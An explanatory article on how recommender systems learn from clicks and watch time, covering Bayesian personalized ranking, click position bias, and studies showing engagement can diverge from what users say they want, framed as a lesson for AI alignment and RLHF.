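# Recommender systems trained on implicit human feedback as a cautionary case for AI alignment

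## What is a recommender system, and what does it learn from?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, such as the videos on a YouTube homepage, the posts in a Facebook feed, or the products an online shop shows beside the one a customer is viewing. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. Amazon launched the first large and widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Social media companies made the technique central to their products only in the 2010s.

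Recommender systems were among the first machine-learning systems to learn from the behaviour of very large numbers of people, most of whom did not intend to teach them anything. When people clicked on a headline or watched a video to the end, the software recorded it, and engineers trained the next model on those records. This matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because chatbots also learn from human feedback, although people give most of that feedback on purpose.

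### From opening the app to seeing a feed

Suppose Ruth opens a video app. The app has to fill her screen almost at once, choosing from what may be billions of videos. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes how most large recommenders do this, drawing on the experience of co-authors who build them.

Moderation has already removed the videos that break the platform's rules. From the rest, a fast, rough model selects a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit Ruth. Many of them can be bad matches, because this step only needs to narrow the selection enough for a slower model to examine each video.

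The slower model predicts what Ruth would do with each candidate: whether she would click, how long she would watch, and whether she would press the thumbs-up. It may use hundreds of inputs, including her past viewing, the video's topic and the time of day. Narayanan summarises the logic as asking how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. Similarity is based mostly on behaviour, so two users count as similar if they have engaged with similar things, and nobody programs in a theory of what holds people's attention.

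The app now needs one number per video. The usual score is a weighted sum, in which the software multiplies each predicted response by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

The model supplies the predictions, and people at the company typically choose the weights. Say the model gives a documentary about the Aral Sea a 1% chance of a click and 14 minutes of viewing if Ruth does click, which makes 0.14 expected minutes. A four-minute clip of someone restoring a rusty vice gets a 5% chance and the full four minutes, or 0.20. The model also puts the chance of a thumbs-up at 0.2% for the documentary and 0.1% for the clip. If the company treats a thumbs-up as worth ten minutes of viewing, the clip wins by 0.21 to 0.16. If it treats a thumbs-up as worth a hundred minutes, the documentary wins by 0.34 to 0.30. Ruth's tastes are the same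 in both cases. (The percentages are invented, but low figures are realistic. On most platforms, Narayanan reports, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with little more than 5%.)

Sorting by score alone could fill the screen with clips from one creator, so many systems rearrange the sorted list for variety before the user sees it.

Then the app logs what happens. Ruth taps a thumbnail advertising a feud between two actors and leaves after twenty seconds. She watches nine tool-restoration clips, each to the end. Shortly before ten o'clock she starts the documentary, watches for ten minutes, gives it a thumbs-up and goes to bed. In a short survey in the app the next morning, she rates the documentary five out of five and the tool clips two. The log also includes the dozens of thumbnails she scrolled past.

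The record of Ruth's evening is added to everyone else's in the data for the next round of training. YouTube says in its help pages that its system learns every day from over 80 billion pieces of information it calls signals. After retraining, the model will probably predict that Ruth and people like her will click on more tool clips, and the app will show them more. The log covers only what an earlier version of the system displayed, which can create a feedback loop. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns of one in which a shop's recommender pushes an item, the item sells more, the learning algorithm treats the extra sales as a sign of quality, and the recommender pushes it harder.

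### Implicit and explicit feedback

Implicit feedback is behaviour that software records as a by-product of use, such as clicks, purchases, searches and watch time. Explicit feedback is an evaluation that a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a written review or a survey answer. Nearly everything in Ruth's log is implicit feedback, but her thumbs-up and survey answers were explicit.

Implicit feedback needs interpreting, while a rating mostly does not. A listener may skip a song because they dislike it or, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, because it doesn't suit the moment. Most platforms use both implicit and explicit feedback. YouTube's list of its main signals includes watch history and search history, which are implicit, and likes, dislikes, "not interested" selections and satisfaction surveys, which are explicit. It also includes channel subscriptions, which fall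 between the two because subscribing is a deliberate act, but people do it to see more of a channel rather than to grade it. YouTube says its homepage recommendations rely primarily on watch history.

### Why companies came to rely on behaviour

The first designers of recommender systems asked users for ratings. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for filtering the discussion forum Usenet, invited readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix started with star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop for researchers and platform staff, explains that designers turned to clicks and purchases because users would not reliably rate every post they read or film they watched. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using click histories. The two approaches overlapped, since Amazon's early "customers who bought this also bought that" recommendations already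 used purchases.

Behavioural data is easy to collect. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) observed in *BPR* that almost any information system already has it, because web servers log every page access. Their paper set out Bayesian personalized ranking, a method of learning from clicks. Behavioural data is also plentiful. Narayanan gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok. At twenty seconds a video, they watch 180 videos a day, and if they skip another 180, four years of use produce more than half a million records of their reactions, far more than anyone would provide by filling in ratings.

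*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) reports that YouTube had thumbs and surveys, but that its engineers trained the model that gathers candidate videos on watches, counting a completed video as a positive example. According to a passage of the paper reproduced on the Chinese developer site CSDN, they chose this implicit feedback because they had orders of magnitude more of it than explicit feedback, which let them recommend obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated. Ratings could also be lopsided. In *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* (2009), YouTube reported that the overwhelming majority of its videos had five stars, and concluded that people rated what they loved and mostly ignored the rest.

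A shortage of ratings cannot be the only reason recommender systems learn from behaviour, because Netflix had plenty of ratings and still downgraded them. Variety reported in 2017 that the company had at one point held over ten billion, and that more than half of its members had rated more than fifty titles. Members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, and then watch the silly films more often. Tubefilter (2017) quoted Netflix's product chief, Todd Yellin, as saying, "What you do versus what you say you like are different things." That is a good reason to use behaviour to predict what members will watch next, but viewing figures cannot show whether viewing or ratings came closer to what members wanted from Netflix.

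The supply of explicit feedback also depends on how a company asks for it. When Netflix tested thumbs in place of stars, ratings activity rose by 200%, according to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. Even tripled, explicit feedback would be far scarcer than implicit feedback, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues say is more plentiful by many orders of magnitude. Controls and surveys have limits too. Workshop participants who operate recommenders told the Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control, and people who see too many surveys stop answering them.

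Behaviour also suits the business, because a service needs people to engage with it whether it earns its money from advertising or subscriptions. And behaviour arrives in time to be useful, since a click comes within seconds. Ruth's company may care a good deal about whether she is still a customer next year, but it has no good way of tracing that back to one thumbnail on one evening.

### Proxies and preferences

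A proxy is a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of the thing they want. The makers of Ruth's app would presumably like her to feel that her evening was well spent, but they cannot see whether she does. YouTube's engineers conceded in 2016 that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" (quoted in The Morning Paper's blog summary of their work, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016), and they modelled watch time instead.

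The most common proxy is engagement, a measured amount of use or interaction. In practice it is often a weighted sum of predicted clicks, comments, shares and time spent, like the score that ordered Ruth's feed. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define it as a set of ordinary user behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation is an assumption, which may hold for one behaviour and fail for another. An explainer from YouTube uses the word more narrowly, to mean how long viewers watch. It separates engagement from appeal (whether viewers click) and satisfaction (whether they like the video, or say so in a survey). By those measures, the actors' feud had only appeal for Ruth. The tool clips had appeal and held her to the end, and the documentary did best on satisfaction. To rank by a single number, a company has to decide how much each of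 these measures counts.

Ruth's evening also shows the difference between two common meanings of "preference". A revealed preference, a term from economics, is one that an observer infers from what a person does. Ruth watched nine clips about tools and only a quarter of the documentary about the Aral Sea, so her revealed preference is for the tools. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and Ruth rated the documentary well above the clips in her survey. Neither is automatically her true preference. She may have watched the clips because she was tired, and she may have given the documentary five because she would like to be someone who watches documentaries.

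A recommender that learns from watch time is built to follow users' revealed preferences over their stated ones. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes modern recommenders as trained on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, and calls that assumption imperfect.

### Alignment, reward models and RLHF

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour agree with the values of whoever it acts for. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to recommenders, where users, designers and society as a whole all have a claim on what the system does. These claims can conflict. For example, an app's owner may benefit when the app keeps a user watching past her bedtime.

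Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts to collect more reward. In a recommender, the action is showing a video, and the reward might be the minutes that the user watches. Myopic optimisation considers only the user's next response, while long-horizon optimisation considers the total reward over many responses, so it might give up a few minutes tonight to gain more next month. Most deployed recommenders were myopic when Stray, Halevy and colleagues wrote in 2022, but reinforcement learning had by then begun to enter practice, largely to raise engagement over the longer term.

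Developers train a reward model to predict human judgments, then use its scores as the reward when they train another model. They do this because training can require far more scores than people could supply. Recommender companies do something similar with surveys. They train a model on the few answers they have, use it to predict how every other user would have answered, and feed the predictions into the ranking.

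Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines the two techniques. Developers of a chatbot collect human judgments of its answers, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Typically, a person is asked to compare two outputs and deliberately choose the better one, usually under instructions. Ruth had no instructions when she picked a ninth clip over the documentary, and she was not evaluating the two for anyone.

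But Ruth's choice and the paid rater's are both used to train a model, and other software then tries to maximize that model's predictions. Recommenders have run on choices like Ruth's for more than two decades, so they offer the longest record available of what does and doesn't go wrong when engineers train a system on what people do, a question that now matters well beyond video apps.

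## How does a model turn clicks into a ranking?

A click log records that Ruth opened a documentary and nine clips about tools, but the model has to rank the whole catalogue for her, including the videos she has never opened. Researchers solved this by treating each click as evidence that the user prefers the clicked item to another, then fitting a model whose scores agree with those comparisons.

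### Links that people skip

The approach developed in web search. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims wanted to train a search engine on its log of users' clicks, without hiring experts to judge which pages were relevant.

Joachims had evidence that the clicked pages in such a log should not all be treated as relevant. It came from LASER, a search engine for the website of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER had run three ranking methods, and people who judged the results found substantial differences in quality. If clicks measured relevance, users of the best method should have clicked nearer the top of the list. But the average click position, over about 1,400 queries, was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three methods. People seemed to click on whatever looked most promising among the first ten or so links, regardless of how good those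 links were.

Joachims treated a click as a relative judgment. In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine", gets ten links, and clicks on the first, third and seventh. If she reads from the top down, she must have seen link 2 and passed over it before clicking on link 3, which suggests that she prefers link 3 to link 2. By the same reasoning, she prefers link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. In general, Joachims inferred that a user prefers a clicked link to every unclicked link above it.

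Her three clicks produce five comparisons. The rule does not compare the clicked links with one another, and it leaves out links 8 to 10, because she may never have looked that far down. The rule depends on people reading from top to bottom, which researchers later tested with eye tracking.

To learn from these pairs, Joachims described the match between a query and a page with a list of features, such as whether Google had put the page in its top ten and how closely the page's title matched the query. His model gives each feature a weight, and a page's score is the weighted sum. Ideally the preferred page of every pair would score higher. Finding the weights that satisfy the largest possible number of pairs is computationally intractable, so his algorithm, the Ranking SVM, solves an easier problem. It asks for the preferred page to lead by at least 1, measures by how much each pair falls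 short, and minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the shortfalls)

where w is the list of weights and C sets how much the shortfalls matter compared with keeping the weights small. Because scores are weighted sums, the gap between two pages' scores depends only on the differences between their features. The task therefore becomes an ordinary classification problem in which each training example is a pair of pages.

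Joachims tried this on Striver, a search engine he built to combine the results of Google and four competitors. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it, and he trained the model on 260 of their queries. He then merged the learned ranking with a rival one so that, at any point down the page, users had seen almost equal numbers of links from each. Users didn't know which ranking a link came from. They clicked on more of the learned ranking's links in 29 queries and on more of Google's in 13. The other 46 queries were ties or drew no clicks. The learned ranking also beat MSNSearch's, by 18 queries to 4.

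This was a small test on one group of AI researchers, and the model had adapted to them, for instance by giving more weight to pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers. The model also built on Google's results, as its second most heavily weighted feature was whether a page appeared in Google's top ten. The idea was still very influential, and a 2015 post on Joachims's work in The Morning Paper lists the paper as a winner of a "test-of-time" award from KDD, a data-mining conference.

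Joachims also added comparisons that no user had made. In the training data, he ranked each clicked page above 50 other pages picked at random from the candidates. He expected most of these comparisons to be right, and they kept the learned ranking stable. Seven years later, another method was trained entirely on comparisons of this kind.

### Training on items that nobody clicked

Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), which Rendle and colleagues presented in 2009, starts from records that contain only positive observations. A shop, for example, knows what each customer has bought. If a product is missing from a customer's record, the shop can't tell whether she dislikes it or would buy it but has never come across it.

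Earlier methods usually labelled every item in a user's history 1 and every other item 0, then trained a model to predict the labels. But the items labelled 0 are the ones the model later has to rank, and a model that fit the labels perfectly would score them all 0 and so could not rank them. These methods worked only because engineers used regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

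BPR trains on triples instead, each made up of a user, an item she has clicked and an item she hasn't. It assumes that she prefers the clicked item. If a catalogue had six videos and Ruth had clicked on two, she would supply 2 × 4 = 8 triples. None of them would compare the two clicked videos with each other, or any two of the unclicked ones. The trained model has to fill in those missing comparisons itself.

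The model computes a score, s(u, i), for each user u and item i. Rendle and colleagues mainly used matrix factorization, which represents each user and item by a short list of numbers, called a vector. To get the score, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them without anyone deciding what they stand for.

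BPR then turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The probability that user u prefers clicked item i to unclicked item j is

P(u prefers i to j) = σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to all of Ruth's scores would not change it.

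Good parameters make the assumed preferences probable. If the pairs are independent of one another, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The "Bayesian" part is a prior belief that parameters are probably close to zero, which adds a penalty for large ones. Training therefore maximises

(sum over all triples of ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j))) − λ‖Θ‖²

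Here Θ is all the numbers in all the vectors, ‖Θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers now usually flip the signs and minimise the result, which they call the BPR loss. Without the penalty, the loss on one triple is −ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)). This is a pairwise loss, a training objective that falls as the model scores the preferred item of a pair higher relative to the other. Chatbot developers use the same loss to fit reward models.

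### One training step

To improve the objective, the algorithm has to know which way to move each parameter. Write x for the gap s(u, i) − s(u, j). The derivative of ln σ(x) with respect to x is 1 − σ(x), so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to a parameter θ is (1 − σ(x)) × ∂x/∂θ. The penalty contributes −2λθ, and the 2 can be absorbed into λ. A step of size α uphill is then

θ ← θ + α × [(1 − σ(x)) × ∂x/∂θ − λθ]

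The last term pulls each parameter towards zero. (The algorithm printed in the BPR paper has a plus sign in front of this term. That is evidently a slip, since it would push parameters away from zero, the opposite of what the objective requires.)

The gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(x), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order, so larger errors change the model more.

Suppose Ruth clicked on the Aral Sea documentary but not on a video about bread ovens, and the model scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives a probability of about 0.38 that Ruth prefers the documentary. The loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97, and the gradient weight is about 0.62.

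Suppose each vector has only two numbers: (1.0, 0.5) for Ruth, (0.2, 0.4) for the documentary and (0.8, 0.2) for the bread ovens. The documentary's score is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the bread ovens' score is 0.9. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, the step adds 0.062 times Ruth's vector to the documentary's vector and subtracts the same amount from the bread ovens' vector. It also moves Ruth's vector by 0.062 times the difference between the two videos' vectors.

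| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the documentary (clicked) | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Score of the bread ovens (unclicked) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability that Ruth prefers the documentary | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Loss | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The order is still wrong, but repeating the step on this triple would put the documentary ahead on the fourth try. If the documentary's score had already been higher by 3, the gradient weight would have been only 0.05, and the scores would barely have changed.

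The step also changes other users' scores, because the documentary has a single vector that is used to compute its score for everyone. Moving that vector towards Ruth's raises the documentary's score for every user whose vector points in a similar direction, and the score for the bread ovens falls for the same users.

A full pass over the data would take far too many of these steps. One dataset that Rendle and colleagues used, with 10,000 users and 4,000 items, yields well over a billion triples. Going through them one user at a time also works badly, because the algorithm then makes thousands of consecutive updates for the same user and clicked item. Rendle and colleagues instead drew triples at random, with replacement, and stopped when the model no longer improved, often after a fraction of a full pass. In their tests, this converged much faster than going user by user.

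### How well it worked

Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on 426,612 purchases from the online shop Rossmann and 565,738 ratings from Netflix. They ignored the star values in the Netflix data and kept only which films each user had rated. They hid one item from each user's history, trained the model on the rest, and checked how often it scored the hidden item above items the user had never bought or rated. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

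Models trained with BPR beat all the others on both datasets. The closest comparison was with a matrix factorization model trained on ones and zeros, with less weight on the zeros. On the Netflix data, BPR did about as well with vectors of 8 numbers as that model did with 128. Since the two models compute their scores the same way, the improvement must have come from how they were trained.

But the test favoured BPR. AUC counts an error whenever an untouched item outranks the hidden one, so it relies on the same assumption as BPR's training. It also gives mistakes far down the list nearly as much weight as mistakes at the top, although users rarely look that far. Rendle himself recommends measures that focus on the first few places in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021). And because the star ratings had been removed, ranking a film that a user hated near the top counted as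 much of a success as ranking one she loved there.

BPR has held up fairly well under other measures. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Netflix result, but found that some popular software packages implemented the method so differently that performance fell by up to 50%. On a large dataset of songs, the paper's own carefully tuned version beat Mult-VAE, a neural network, by 10% on a measure that rewards putting the right items near the top, though a simple linear model called EASE beat both. BPR came first on Yelp reviews, where the data was split by date so that models had to predict later reviews from earlier ones.

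Part of the gain from tuning came from a better choice of unclicked items. The model learns little from most random ones because they are so unsuitable that it already scores them low. In 2014, Rendle and Freudenthaler proposed picking harder ones, which the model scores higher. When Milogradskii and colleagues did so, their main version improved by 3 to 5%. But the most instructive examples are also among the most likely to be mislabelled, because an unclicked video that the model scores highly for Ruth may be one she would enjoy but hasn't seen.

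### What BPR assumes

BPR assumes that a user prefers every item she has clicked on to every item she hasn't. It therefore ranks the video about the actors' feud, which Ruth abandoned after twenty seconds, above every video she has never opened. It treats the documentary the same way, and her five-star survey answer makes no difference.

It also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ruth watched nine tool clips one evening when she was tired. In a catalogue of a million videos, those nine clicks become about nine million comparisons, and the objective counts each one as separate evidence. This also gives heavy users extra influence. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) shows that the full objective weights each user by the number of items she has clicked on multiplied by the number she hasn't. With a million videos, someone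 with 500 clicks counts about fifty times as much as someone with ten.

The most serious problem with BPR is that it ignores exposure, meaning whether the user ever saw the item. Joachims's rule left out links below the last click because the user might not have seen them. BPR makes no such exclusion, even though a user of a large platform sees only a tiny part of the catalogue. Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui (2021), in *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, point out that the missing clicks are not spread evenly, because users are less likely to be shown less popular items. If an app seldom shows a video, the video gets few clicks and appears in training mostly as the losing item. This can create a feedback loop in which the model ranks the video lower and the app shows it even less.

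### Correcting for what users never saw

One common correction is inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to clicks on items that users were unlikely to see. If an app showed a video to one user in a hundred, each click on it counts a hundred times. This removes the bias if the exposure probabilities are right, but researchers often have to estimate them. Some have based their estimates on an item's popularity, which can mislead because a video may be unpopular even though many people saw it. Large weights also make the results erratic, because one stray click on an obscure video can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

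Damak and colleagues describe several alternatives. Some researchers keep unclicked items as negative examples but give them less weight. Others train the model to estimate exposure along with preference, which requires assumptions about how exposure is distributed.

A platform can also log which items it displayed. Rendle explains that the model which reorders a short list of candidates can learn from these records, so it doesn't have to guess about unseen items. But a model trained only on displayed items tends to do badly at the earlier step of picking those candidates from the entire catalogue, because it has to score many items unlike any it has learned from.

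### Pairwise losses in 2025 and 2026

BPR is still widely used, at least among researchers. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) calls the BPR loss the standard objective for models trained on implicit feedback, and *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) calls it widely adopted. Companies may use a different loss. For example, the model in Ruth's app that predicts the chance of a click on each video could use a pointwise loss, which measures the error of each prediction separately.

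The main rival for ranking a whole catalogue is the softmax loss, which compares the clicked item with all the others at once. It sets the probability that the user picks item i at

e^s(u, i) / (sum of e^s(u, j) over every item j in the catalogue)

With only two items, softmax is the same as BPR's formula, and scores of 0.4 and 0.9 again give 0.38. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) counts softmax among the most widely used objectives in machine learning, both for recommenders and for language models. However, it requires adding up millions of terms at every step, so engineers often use a random sample of items instead.

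*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) argues for losses that cover the whole list, because pairwise losses can converge slowly and their results depend heavily on which unclicked items the algorithm draws. A softmax loss uses more of the catalogue at each step, but if Ruth clicks on the documentary, it still treats every video the app never showed her as one she turned down.

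## What do clicks and watch time fail to say about what people want?

Even if the app had shown Ruth every video in its catalogue, her clicks and watch time could mislead the engineers who train models on them. People tend to click whatever is at the top of a list, and they sometimes keep watching when they would rather have stopped. Watch time is also only a proxy for how much an app benefits its users, so researchers have looked for more direct measures.

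### Clicks depend on the order of the list

Joachims's 2002 rule, that a searcher prefers a clicked link to the unclicked links above it, relies on people reading from the top down. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this by tracking people's eyes in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to use Google for ten tasks, such as finding the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and got usable eye movements from 29 of them. They then recruited 22 more students and altered the order of Google's results for some of them, which none of the students suspected. Of the 16 who gave usable data, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two links swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. Separate judges ranked the links by how promising they looked.

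The students mostly read from the top down. They looked at the first two links about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google may simply have put the best link first, and the swapped condition helps check this. When the judges thought the first link in the swapped list was better, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the judges thought the second was better, students still clicked on the first alone 10 times and on the second alone 7 times. Clicks therefore depended on position as well as quality. Joachims and colleagues called the effect of position trust bias, because the students seemed to trust Google to have put the best link at the top.

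Reversing the list made students look at more links and click less often, and the average position of a click moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had chosen the same pages as before, it would have moved to about 8.3, since the page in first place was now tenth. They also clicked worse links. Among clicks in the top five positions, the average link was 3.27 in the judges' ranking, compared with 2.67 for students who saw the normal or swapped order. Whether someone clicks a link therefore depends on what else is on the page and on where the search engine has put the link.

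For these reasons, Joachims and colleagues rejected treating a click as an absolute judgment that a page is relevant. Clicks were much more accurate when interpreted as preferences for one result over another. In the first round, the preferences inferred by Joachims's rule agreed with the judges' 80.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy. Agreement was slightly lower, at 78.2%, when judges assessed the pages themselves instead of the short descriptions on the results page. A follow-up by Joachims (2007) found that preferences inferred this way are also reasonably accurate when they compare results from successive searches in which someone rewords a query.

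Other relative readings failed, though. When the list was reversed, the assumption that people prefer the links they click later to those they clicked earlier was right only 28.6% of the time. The experiment also provides no evidence for BPR's comparisons with videos that the app never showed. And the students' tasks had right answers, so a judge could say which link was better, but no judge could say which video was better for Ruth's evening.

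### Watching more than you want to

Inferences from skipped links still assume that people choose what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

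Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video, and if the video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the user's welfare in the model consists only of the reflective self's gains and losses.

Four quantities determine what happens:

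- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that a video tempts the impulsive self into watching another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user watches another p/(1 − p) videos before one fails to tempt her, and loses W on each. Adding the two parts together gives

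expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose a video Ruth wants is worth 2 to her and her time is worth 1. At first q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, so she watches five videos she wants and one she doesn't. The company then tests two changes. One makes the videos more tempting, raising p to 0.75. The other keeps her interested longer, raising q to 6/7.

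| | Videos she wants | Videos after she has had enough | Session length | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting feed | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More satisfying feed | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen her session from six videos to eight, but one halves the session's value to her and the other raises it by half. The company could not tell the two changes apart from session length alone, and Ruth's nine tool clips might belong in either row.

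If the company kept making the videos more tempting, Ruth's sessions would grow to ten videos, and a session that long would be worth nothing to her. If the videos became any more tempting, she would stop opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is how a platform's heaviest users can end up quitting "cold turkey".

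More tempting videos can sometimes benefit the user. Suppose the more tempting videos are also better, so that v rises from 2 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.8. Value and engagement then rise together at first. Value peaks when Ruth watches about seven videos, then falls while engagement keeps rising, until she is watching about 19 and getting no value from them.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy. It goes wrong only because it takes longer sessions as evidence of happier users, so removing the profit motive would not fix the problem. But the model is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Someone who thinks Ruth knows what she wants as well at nine in the evening as she does the next morning will not accept how the model measures her welfare.

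### Measuring value

Social scientists often use observable indicators to measure things they can't observe, such as quality of life or political ideology. They then argue over whether the indicators capture the thing they care about, a question known as construct validity. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) applied this approach to Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated the probability that a user valued a tweet, given everything she did with it.

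To do this they needed an "anchor", an action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that a user who presses it on a tweet does not value that tweet.

As an invented example, suppose users press the button on 10% of the notifications they click on but don't value. If they press it on 3.5% of all the notifications they click on, then they don't value 35% of those notifications and do value the other 65%. The logs record the 3.5%, but estimating the 10% requires further assumptions. Milli and colleagues compared notifications Twitter sent at random with notifications an algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others.

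They fitted the model to three days of data from Twitter notifications. The model started with a probability of 0.5 that the user valued the tweet. A click raised this to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77, a reply to 0.93, a like to 0.95 and a retweet to 0.96. Lingering for more than six seconds raised it to 0.80, and for more than twenty seconds to 0.99. An engineer could rank tweets by these probabilities instead of choosing a weight for each behaviour by hand.

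The results depend heavily on how the model links the behaviours to one another. An earlier version left out the fact that people often open a notification before pressing "See less often". It gave a probability of only 0.32 that a user valued something they clicked on, which treated a click as evidence against valuing it. Milli and colleagues sensibly corrected the model, but this means that their own expectations influenced which version they kept. The final version also gives a quote tweet a probability of 1, which would mean that nobody quotes a tweet to mock it.

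Such a model is hard to check. Recommender researchers usually judge a new method by whether it raises engagement, but that test can't show whether a measure of something else works. Milli, Belli and Hardt instead checked whether the model's probabilities were plausible, for instance whether a like counted for more than a click.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

A more direct approach is to ask people about the tweets in their own feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension covered each participant's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that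 participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

The baseline was the chronological feed, which reflected people's own choices of whom to follow. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The table gives the difference the algorithm made in standard deviations, which measure how much each answer varied in the chronological feed.

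| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
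| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the increase in expressed anger was 0.75. Because participants' own politics might have affected how they read the tweets, the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions and politics, and the pattern was similar.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy for what people want. Twitter's internal experiments had found that its engagement-ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did. Participants said they preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

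Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets in a person's set 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the person wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more from those they already agree with. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

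This part of the study was exploratory and drew on a small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also captured each person's feeds only at particular moments, so it can't show what would happen if people used a stated-preference feed for a year and tweet writers adapted to it.

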